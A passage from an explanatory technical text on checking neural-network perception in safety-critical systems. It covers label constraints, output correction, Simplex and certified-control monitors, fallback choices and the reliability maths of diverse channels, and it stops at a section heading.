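Requiring two warnings cut false alarms from 16 to 2 but missed 7 more inconsistencies. Requiring three warnings caught only 11 inconsistencies. The study did not test whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

Kang and colleagues also used the assertions to improve the networks. When the detector briefly missed a vehicle, a program filled in the missing box from the vehicle's positions in nearby frames. They retrained the video detector on 1,000 frames, three quarters of which had triggered the flicker rule, and its score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. Retraining removes errors rather than rejecting outputs that contain them. It probably also makes the rule less useful as a check afterwards, because more of the remaining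 errors will persist from frame to frame and the rule won't detect them.

### Common-sense constraints on labels

Engineers can also write down which labels may occur together. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) does this for 22 driving videos, in which each road user or traffic light has labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. It sets 243 constraints on the 41 possible labels. Most forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others require that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist, or that every object have at least one label for what it is.

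The researchers kept only constraints that held for every labelled object in the videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. They had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some of the human labels broke it. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the constraints rule out all but about 5 million, or one in 440,000.

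Six video networks, all among the best at the time, broke at least one constraint in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes labeled a light both red and green. But many of the violations probably came from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A prediction with no labels breaks two constraints, because it names neither an object nor a location. The share of predictions with violations reached 99% when the researchers raised the score a label needed to count, which left fewer labels.

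A check that rejected every prediction with a violation would have rejected nearly all of these networks' output. Training the networks with the constraints improved accuracy in most cases, by about one point out of 100 for one network, but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions with violations. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) continued this work, using constraints such as "A traffic light cannot turn left".

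By 2026, some researchers were replacing the hand-written terms in such rules with learned ones. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a rule such as "the robot's gripper is holding the object" needs an extra detector to check it, and that this detector can itself fail. They let the engineer supply example pictures instead. A trained network turns the examples and the current camera image into embeddings, and the rule tests the distance between them. In their illustration, the gripper must stay empty, so the distance to the nearest picture of an empty gripper must stay within 0.409. The distance is 0.403 in one frame and 0.427 in the next, when the gripper has taken hold of an object, and the monitor raises an alarm.

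This allows rules about things that are hard to define. However, an engineer can still read the rule's logic but can't tell what the distance measures, and a change in lighting might increase the distance as much as a grasped object does. Other recent work keeps hand-written physics rules and adds another sensor. For example, *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) compares each predicted vehicle with the radar signal it should produce.

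### Correcting an answer instead of refusing it

If a network's answer breaks a rule, a program can change it to the nearest answer that obeys all the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver to find the fewest labels to add or remove so that a prediction satisfied all 243 constraints. The solver took about a thousandth of a second per prediction. The corrections slightly reduced accuracy for all six networks. The most accurate network's score fell from 30.78 to 30.56 out of 100.

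Making the fewest changes can remove the wrong label, because if the network reports both red and green, removing either one satisfies the constraint. The researchers therefore tried a second version, which prefers to change labels that the network is less sure of or usually gets wrong. Accuracy never fell with this version, but no network gained more than 0.2 points, even though the solver removed violations from more than nine in ten predictions. This is partly because the accuracy measure depends on how the network ranks its predictions by score, and the solver moved each changed score only just past the cut-off.

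Correction can also hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose the light is red, but the network reports both red and green, with a slightly higher score for green. The solver may then remove red and pass on only green. The car could have slowed down in response to the contradiction, but the software that plans its path no longer receives any sign of it.

Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, corrected outlines of the heart that other programs had drawn on MRI scans. They wrote 16 criteria for identifying anatomically impossible outlines, such as those in which the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, has a hole, appears twice or touches the right ventricle. Where a criterion needed a numerical limit, they set it so that no medically relevant outline in the training data, which included diseased hearts, would break it.

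The program uses a trained network to correct heart outlines that are impossible under the hand-written criteria. The network can describe any heart outline with 32 numbers and turn the numbers back into an outline. The researchers used it to generate 4 million outlines that satisfied all the criteria. When a new outline breaks a criterion, the program finds the nearest of these valid examples and moves the outline's 32 numbers towards those of the example. It searches for how far to move them in five steps, halving the range each time, and keeps the smallest change that satisfies the criteria.

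The table shows four of the eleven programs whose results were corrected, on about 1,080 images. The Dice score measures how much an outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The ejection fraction is the share of the left ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat, and doctors calculate it from the outlines.

| Program | Impossible outlines before | After | Dice score before | After | Error in ejection fraction before | After |
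|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zotti-2 | 55 | 0 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 2.54% | 2.62% |
| Isensee | 128 | 0 | 0.926 | 0.923 | 2.16% | 2.20% |
| Wolterink | 324 | 0 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 2.75% | 2.84% |
| Yang | 572 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.752 | 6.22% | 9.10% |

The correction removed every impossible outline, but the Dice score fell slightly for all eleven programs, and the error in the ejection fraction rose for ten of them. Painchaud and colleagues reasonably describe most of these changes as very small. The exception is Yang, which had produced impossible outlines on more than half the images. After correction, its outlines looked like hearts but overlapped less with the experts' outlines, and its error in the ejection fraction grew by almost half. The largest distance between its outlines and the experts' did improve, falling from 27.5 to 10.2 mm, probably because the correction removed stray patches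 far from the heart.

The method also needs a reasonable original outline, because it uses that outline to locate the heart and work out which way it is turned. In a second test on 2,000 ultrasound images, it removed every impossible outline for six of seven programs and left two of 101 for the seventh. A faster version, which uses only a trained network and doesn't test its result against the criteria, left seven of Isensee's 128 impossible outlines on the MRI scans.

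If the criteria had been used only as a check, the Isensee program would have sent 128 images, or about 12%, to a person to redraw. Correction saves that work. But a broken criterion also shows that the program handled the image poorly, and a clinician who receives only the corrected outline doesn't know this. A system can both correct the outline and mark it for review. It can also leave outlines that need large changes uncorrected. It is better to replace a program like Yang, which drew impossible outlines on half the images.

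### The errors that remain look right

A consistency rule catches wrong answers that are impossible but misses those that are plausible. If the rule holds for every correct answer, as the passport arithmetic does, it never rejects a correct one and so doesn't reduce availability. A rule that is only usually true can reject correct answers. For example, the flicker rule may flag a correct output when a car briefly disappears from view behind a lorry.

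The residual hazard depends on how many of the network's errors are plausible enough to pass the check. Networks learn from correct examples, so their mistakes tend to resemble correct answers. They are more likely to confuse a 6 with a G, or one runway with another, than to produce something random. An engineer therefore can't estimate a check's coverage by counting the answers it forbids. Random labels would satisfy the driving constraints only once in 440,000 attempts, and random characters would match a check digit once in ten, but a network's errors may pass more often. The estimate has to be based on the errors the network actually makes.

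A low number of impossible answers also does not show that a network is accurate. Of the eleven programs, Isensee drew the most accurate outlines but had more than twice as many impossible ones as Zotti-2. Giunchiglia and colleagues similarly found that the more accurate networks did not break fewer constraints on driving labels.

Plausible errors are also harder for a person to notice. A hole in the wall of a heart is easy to see, but to notice that a smooth outline is slightly too large, a clinician has to compare it closely with the scan, and almost has to redraw it. Once a correction has removed the obvious mistakes, people may trust the remaining answers too much. If officers or clinicians are expected to catch what the check misses, the designer should test whether they can find plausible errors in examples that have already passed it.

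Engineers can look for these blind spots before the system is in use. For each rule, they can take correct answers and introduce errors that a network is likely to make, such as swapping characters that look alike, moving all the runway corners together or enlarging a heart outline by a few millimetres. Any error that passes the rule but matters to the user needs another check, which must use information that the network's answer doesn't contain. The passport chip provides such a check, because a misread number fails to unlock it.

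## Adding a second channel without a neural network, and a fallback

A check that uses only the network's output may not detect an obstacle the network missed. A second channel can detect it by taking its own measurements from a sensor. In a car, this channel often uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and brakes if it detects a solid object ahead that the network has not reported. Engineers have to make this channel trustworthy without using a neural network, and decide what the car does when the two channels disagree.

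### The Simplex architecture

Many of these designs follow Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system runs two controllers in parallel. One, which may contain a neural network, performs well but is too complex to verify. The other is simple, conservative and carefully verified. A switch selects which one controls the machine.

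*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers set the switch. The engineers define a safe region, the set of states in which nothing bad, such as a collision, has happened. Inside it they mark out a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, the switch hands control to the simple controller.

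For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. At that speed, the recovery region includes every position at least 15 metres from the obstacle. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the switch has to act at 16.5 metres.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

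This form of Simplex protects against a bad controller but not against bad perception. If the network misses a parked lorry, both controllers receive a description of an empty road, so nothing triggers the switch.

### From obstacle height to safe speed

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) close this gap by giving the simple channel its own obstacle detector. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that in each one, the driving software had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it. They therefore reduced the task to detecting whether there is something ahead that the car could hit.

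Answering that question takes much less information than driving does. The channel doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry. It needs the obstacle's height only to rule out things the car can pass under, such as a road sign on a gantry. It can miss a car hidden behind a wall as long as it detects the wall. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only makes the ride slower and less comfortable, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the researchers set a strict limit on overestimates.

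The detector is an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. For each horizontal direction, it takes the LiDAR points from the lowest beam upwards and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope stays near zero on a flat road. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm assigns that point and all the points above it to an obstacle. Two beams that hit an upright surface always trigger the rule, because the line between the points they hit is vertical. A single beam triggers it only if the line from the last point on the road to the point it hits is steep enough.

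The researchers could therefore prove which obstacles the algorithm must find. The gaps between neighbouring beams widen with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. They fitted a straight line above the exact limits, which gives a simple condition for guaranteed detection:

height ≥ a × distance + b

The constants *a* and *b* depend mainly on the angles of the beams and the height of the sensor. Turned round, the condition gives the distance at which the channel is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height:

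detection distance = (height − b) / a

Subtracting a safety margin leaves the distance *D* in which the car has to stop. If the car brakes at *B* and the system takes *L* seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

v = √((BL)² + 2BD) − BL

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used an obstacle 0.75 metres high (the rear of a saloon car), braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres. These values gave a safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. By the same formula, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed, although the sensor can measure up to 100 metres. The sensor has 32 beams spread over about 41 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, the vertical gaps between them are about half a metre at 21 metres and 1.2 metres at 50 metres.

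The following table changes one parameter at a time and applies the same formula.

| Condition | Distance available for stopping | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the simulated car | 21.1 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 21.1 m | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road | 21.1 m | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Detection at twice the distance | 42.3 m | 25.1 m/s (90 km/h) |
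| Haze that cuts the sensor's range to 10 m | 9.9 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |

The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. In the researchers' own measurements, the safety channel's worst computing times add up to about 0.05 seconds. That would lower the limit only to 17.4 m/s, but a real car also has to wait for the next scan and for the brakes to build up pressure.

The haze figure comes from the researchers' rule of thumb that haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre. The formula would still allow about 13 km/h, but that result would be meaningless because the sensor sits 2.3 metres above the road and none of its beams would reach the ground.

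The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- Every beam that hits a solid object within range returns a signal. Fog, rain, smoke, and very reflective or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam. The simulated sensor takes one sample per degree, so at 21 metres an obstacle has to be about 37 cm wide, and a lamp post could fall between two samples.
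- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. Very close obstacles need additional sensors lower on the car.
- The obstacle is at least as tall as the chosen minimum, and is stationary or moving away.
- Messages between the parts of the system arrive on time and without loss.

Someone also has to choose the minimum height. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical standard that requires cars to detect everything at least 10 cm tall, and a road rule that requires all vehicles and structures to be taller than that. Such rules could cover lorries and barriers, but not a fallen exhaust pipe.

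### Tests on real scans and with injected faults

Bansal and colleagues first ran the detector on LiDAR recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. They picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random, containing 98,224 labelled obstacles, and excluded those too close for the main sensor and those the car was not at risk of hitting, which left 7,565. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 of the detections, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They concluded that the detector had missed none of these obstacles. In 153 of the inspected cases, they judged the label to be too large or out of place, and in the other 10, the detector had found the vehicle but split it into two boxes.

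This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4 in 10,000. The cases are not all independent, because successive scans often show the same vehicle. All the scenes had clear weather, and the test did not count false alarms.

The researchers then tested the whole system in a driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo 5.0 as the main driving software. The car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at one of eight speeds, from one of ten starting distances. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for 2,400 runs in all. In the first configuration, Apollo drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gave the best possible stopping result. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the network's output and left the second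 channel to respond.

Below 17.71 m/s, the third configuration gave the same outcomes as braking from the start. Above that speed, it led to more collisions, as the theory allowed. Because the researchers injected the faults, the test measures how the system responds to a missed obstacle, not how often Apollo misses one. The main scenario also had only one type of obstacle and no traffic behind the car.

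The second channel's effect on false alarms is less clear. In another run, the vehicle stood in the next lane and the car only had to drive past. The second channel added some braking, partly because of brief false detections, but this had little effect on speed. That run started at 1 m/s, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on a motorway.

### Asking the controller for evidence

Jackson and colleagues considered a monitor with its own simple perception and rejected it. Their approach requires a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and they think no conventional monitor can do all three in a self-driving car. For example, a simple rule might brake when a tenth of the LiDAR points are close, but heavy snow can trigger it, and it would miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the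 view. A program that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would be hard to verify.

Their alternative, certified control, makes the main controller prove that its plan is safe. The controller can use any software, including neural networks. It filters out the snow and selects LiDAR points that show a clear path, and it sends them to a small checker with the proposed action. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the controller can choose points but can't invent them. The checker then tests three conditions:

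1. Every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points stay below a set limit.

If all three hold, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and filters out its points, the missing points leave a hole, and the checker rejects the plan.

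The checker had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, including its software libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code met its specification, and used an automated solver to check the main geometric step for up to about 100 points. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker accepted clear paths through the confetti. When they altered the controller to ignore the cables, the checker rejected its plan.

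The researchers reported no error rates, and the controller they tested contained no neural network, so the test demonstrated the method but didn't establish its reliability. They also timed the cryptographic signatures but didn't build them into the car. The checker can miss thin or slanted objects, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock because both leave the same hole.

Certified control falls between an output check and a second channel, because the controller selects the points used as evidence, but the points are the sensor's own measurements. A fault in the controller can therefore block a safe plan, which Jackson and colleagues admit is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

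### Checking railway signs by their shape

In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023), the certificate is a camera image with the sign's position and type. The study covers three signs from German shunting yards. One means stop, and the other two allow the train to proceed. They look alike except for the angle of a pattern with two similar halves. A YOLOv8 network finds and classifies the sign. The checker then looks in that part of the image for two separate shapes of similar size and direction, within 18 degrees of the angle expected for that sign.

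The researchers tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs. The table shows how many detections remained after the check. The last column gives the share of correct detections that the checker rejected.

| Network | Wrong detections before | After | Correct detections before | After | Correct detections refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 | 14.9% |
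| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 | 14.8% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 | 10.0% |

The checker removed almost every wrong detection, but it could not find the signs that the networks had missed, which made up 39% to 48% of the total. The researchers made the test images by blurring and resizing a small number of original signs and pasting them onto railway scenes, so real signs may vary more. They also had not yet verified the checker's own code.

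Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then put the checker into a simulated train. They also added a rule based on a map of the signals. Under this rule, the train stops if it detects no signal where the map shows one, and ignores detections anywhere else. They ran each configuration 500 times.

| Protection | Distance travelled (model units) | Safe runs |
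|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Map rule | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Map rule and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Map rule and checker, with stop signals exempt | 247.0 | 80.4% |

Without protection, the train was safe only because the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved. Adding the checker to the map rule made the system less safe. In some runs, the train correctly recognised a proceed signal, which then changed back to stop, and the checker rejected the correct new detection. The map rule did not intervene because the train had already detected a signal at that position, so the train ran past the stop signal.

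The checker's refusals were dangerous because the system discarded refused stop signals and carried on, which can cause an accident. Refusing a proceed signal usually just delays the train. Exempting stop signals from the check brought safety back to about the level of the map rule alone, but almost one run in five was still unsafe. The images also came from collections of video frames, not from continuous train journeys.

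### Choosing the fallback

Engineers have to choose and test the fallback as carefully as the check. The main options for a vehicle are to stop, slow down, hand control to a person, or continue with a more cautious estimate.

Stopping works well for a slow robot in an empty corridor, but on a motorway it can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 30 metres apart, and the first brakes at 7.5 m/s² because of a false alarm. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide after about 3.4 seconds, with a speed difference of 40 km/h. If the first car had slowed at 2 m/s² and the second had still braked at 7.5 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 metres. Stopping is also dangerous on a level crossing, in a burning tunnel or just beyond a blind bend, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

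A hard stop is justified if the obstacle is likely enough to be real. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *H* the harm of hitting it and *S* the harm of stopping for nothing. Braking is the better choice if

p > S / (S + H)

If a needless stop does one-twentieth as much harm as a collision, the car should brake when *p* exceeds about 5%. With a lorry close behind, a needless stop does more harm, so *S* is larger and the car should require stronger evidence before braking. A fixed braking rule can't adjust for this unless engineers give the channel information about what is behind the car.

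Slowing down gives the system time to take more measurements, but it has to begin early. Braking at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 225 metres to stop. Perception Simplex therefore specifies a permanent speed limit as well as an emergency brake, although the researchers did not enforce the limit in their simulations. The limit adds some time to every journey, even when the network makes no mistakes.

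During a handover at 30 m/s, a driver who takes 5 seconds to understand the situation covers 150 metres. Jackson and colleagues also point out that people become less vigilant while they supervise an automated car. A handover is therefore reasonable when the system can warn the driver early, for example before a stretch of road outside its operating domain, but not as the response to an obstacle 50 metres ahead.

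The fourth option keeps the vehicle moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests it on a simulated cruise control that follows another car and stays in its lane. Networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. Another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values, produces a range of states that could have led to those estimates. A hand-written formula picks the riskiest state in that range, and the controller acts as if that state were the true one. For example, if the estimated distance is 30 metres but the range runs from 22 to 34, the controller assumes 22.

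The researchers combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods, giving 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. Trips in those 33 scenarios took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, a much smaller delay than stopping would cause.

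The benefit depended heavily on the steering method. With the simplest one, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe, compared with 12 and 6 for the other two. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the true state sometimes falling outside the predicted range. The proof of safety assumes that the range always contains the true state, but on new data it did so 91.2% of the time. Since a neural network produces the range, the correction isn't an independent channel, and a system that uses it still needs a way to stop when the range is wrong.

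These options can also work in sequence. A car could act on the cautious estimate first, slow down if the channels still disagree, and brake hard only when the remaining distance approaches the stopping distance. The designer has to check that each stage leaves enough time for the next.

### What driving companies say they use

Several companies describe similar arrangements without giving rates of missed obstacles or false braking. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end network, which does the main driving, with a parallel "classical" stack, which adds redundancy and safety limits. In this industry, "classical" often means modular and may include neural networks for perception, so the second stack may use them too.

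Waymo wrote in December 2025 that its driving model produces trajectories and information for validating them, and that the car checks a trajectory on board before following it. If the same model supplies the plan and the information used to check it, this is closer to an output check than to a second channel, because an object the model missed could be absent from both.

Mobileye calls its scheme primary, guardian and fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback system's answer. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently in one case in 1,000, this happens in about 3 cases in a million. But if a shared cause, such as low sun, makes two of them fail in one case in 100,000, that adds 10 cases in a million, more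 than all the independent failures. Mobileye bases its claim of independence partly on separate sensors, with cameras in one system and radar and LiDAR in another. Each part may still contain neural networks, so the scheme relies more on the parts being different than on their being simple.

### What simplicity can guarantee

Engineers favor a simple channel because they can prove what it will do. Perception Simplex supports this claim for a narrow question. Engineers can use the height condition to work out which obstacles the algorithm will find and how fast the car may travel. Nobody has derived a comparable guarantee for a large detection network on the open road. Retraining the network doesn't change the condition, although it may change the share of the network's errors that the channel catches.

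The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the program's later steps, which remove noise and draw boxes around obstacles. A fault in those steps could still hide an obstacle. If the network and the second channel use the same LiDAR, a dirty sensor window can also blind both.

Jackson and colleagues' objection still applies to Perception Simplex, which can be verified partly because it gives up some protection, for example against low debris, in fog or at high speed. Whether it also avoids needless interventions is largely untested. Such channels can still be useful, and Jackson and colleagues themselves say that simple monitors can help without being sufficient. Certified control avoids the difficulty with snow, but only where the controller can produce evidence that a short program can check. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still recommended a Simplex layer,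 with a verified controller ready to take over, for systems built on much larger models.

The narrow question also limits what the second channel can do after it detects a fault. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the second channel brakes. Once the network detects it, the channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash with another vehicle. The channel can't compare those outcomes, so it leaves the decision to the unverified software.

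Engineers can add channels for other questions only where a simple measurement provides the answer. Distance measurements don't help with a traffic light, but a map can show where to expect a signal, and a short program can check the lamp's colour and position. Even with both, the car still depends on a camera image, and the map will be wrong when roadworks add a temporary light.

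## Estimating how much a check adds

Engineers can estimate the benefit of a check by multiplying two numbers:

system failure rate = network's failure rate × (1 − coverage)

Coverage here is the share of dangerous errors that the check and fallback make harmless. If the network misses 1% of obstacles and coverage is 99%, the system fails on one obstacle in 10,000.

The formula is correct if the engineers measured coverage on the errors of the network they are about to use. It can give a badly wrong estimate if they substitute something easier to measure, such as how often the check fails on obstacles in general, or the coverage they measured with an older network.

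Such substitutions are tempting because they save a lot of testing. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives figures for how many demands, or situations requiring the system to act, a test needs. To be 99% confident that a part fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, testers have to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. Testing two such parts separately takes about 9,200 demands. If engineers could multiply the two failure rates, they could then claim no more than one failure in a million demands. Confirming that claim by testing the whole system would take about 4.6 million demands.

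### When the same fog defeats both parts

Suppose a network and a LiDAR rule each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same obstacle. Both then miss 1% of 1% of obstacles, or 100 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each part's misses happen in dense fog that blinds both at once. These shared misses account for 1,000 obstacles in a million. Each part's other misses, 0.9% of obstacles, overlap by chance on about 81 more. The system therefore misses about 1,081 obstacles in a million, nearly 11 times the number that multiplying the two miss rates would give, and the coverage is 89% instead of 99%.

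Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It limits the benefit of improving either part in other conditions. Halving the LiDAR rule's misses outside the fog would reduce the total only from 1,081 to about 1,041.

Multiplying the two miss rates also gives the wrong answer when fog makes misses more likely but not certain. Suppose 5% of obstacles appear in fog, and the network and the rules each miss 10.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, or 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 575 obstacles in a million, while multiplying 1% by 1% gives 100.

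If the network and the LiDAR rule have different weaknesses, they can miss fewer of the same obstacles than they would if their misses were independent. This happens, for example, if the network's miss rate is higher in darkness and the rule's is higher in fog, with 5% of obstacles in each condition and none in both.

| How the misses are related | Obstacles that both parts miss, per million |
|---|---|
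| Independent | 100 |
| A tenth of each part's misses shared | 1,081 |
| Both parts worse in fog | 575 |
| Network worse in darkness, LiDAR rule worse in fog | 75 |

### Why separately written programs fail together

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a further million tests and compared their outputs with a trusted reference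 program's.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. Given their failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if they had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching can't explain the result. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software.

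Voting still helped on average. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Knight and Leveson found that groups of three programs were about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer can't assume that a particular system will get the average benefit.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended an earlier theory of why this happens. In the theory, each input has a difficulty θ, the chance that a program written for the task will fail on it. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so a second program is also more likely to fail, even if the programmers never spoke to each other. For two programs A and B with overall failure rates *p*,

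P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both programs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the fog example, it adds 475 joint misses per million to the 100 expected if the two programs missed independently. In the example with darkness and fog, it removes 25.

Littlewood and Miller showed that using different development methods can make joint failures less likely. This supports pairing a network with a hand-written rule that uses a different sensor. The separate sensor matters because a network and a rule can both fail on the same blurred image, even if they were built differently.

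Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with them. Versions from one model might well repeat its mistakes, so developers would also need to test whether the versions fail independently. Even that test is impractical for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

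### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Engineers can multiply probabilities in one case. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that it may have no design faults. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's primary part has about 100,000 lines of code, while its secondary part is hard-wired and doesn't depend on software. Either part can shut down the reactor.

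Instead of B's failure rate, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Their argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. A's failure on one hard demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect, and engineers can multiply the two probabilities.

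This gives an upper limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

To count as perfect, B must never have a safety-critical failure, however long it runs. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification is good evidence of this, but the specification may be wrong. If B fails even once in its final tests, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it. Each channel must also be able to make the system safe by itself, and the channels must share as little machinery as possible.

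Even then, both channels may share a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which doubles the estimate in the example to two in 100,000. If engineers reduced both of the other probabilities to one in 10,000, their product would be only one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. To lower the total further, the engineers would need better evidence against common causes.

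An incident in 2005 shows how shared logic can defeat a separate monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam. The fuel-control computer couldn't get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel warning unless both fuel computers had failed. A car would have the same weakness if its software ignored the second channel whenever the network reported that it was working normally.

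The limit is hard to apply to perception. The LiDAR rule in Perception Simplex, for example, can miss obstacles in fog, a condition its proof excludes. If the car has to drive in fog, the rule's probability of imperfection is 1, and the limit is no better than the network's failure rate. Engineers can exclude fog from the operating domain if the car can reliably recognise it and stop driving in time. Otherwise they have to include fog in *C*. If one obstacle in 10,000 appears in fog that makes both channels fail, *C* is at least ten times the value that Littlewood and Rushby suggest.

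A second channel that can act alone also adds false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby calculate these separately from misses, because a channel can miss an obstacle only when there is one but can raise a false alarm at any time. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in 100 hours and the network misses one such case in 100. The second channel is then needed once in 10,000 hours. At ten decisions a second, it makes 360 million decisions in that time. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the car could brake needlessly up to 360 times for each time the second channel is needed.

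### How retraining changes coverage

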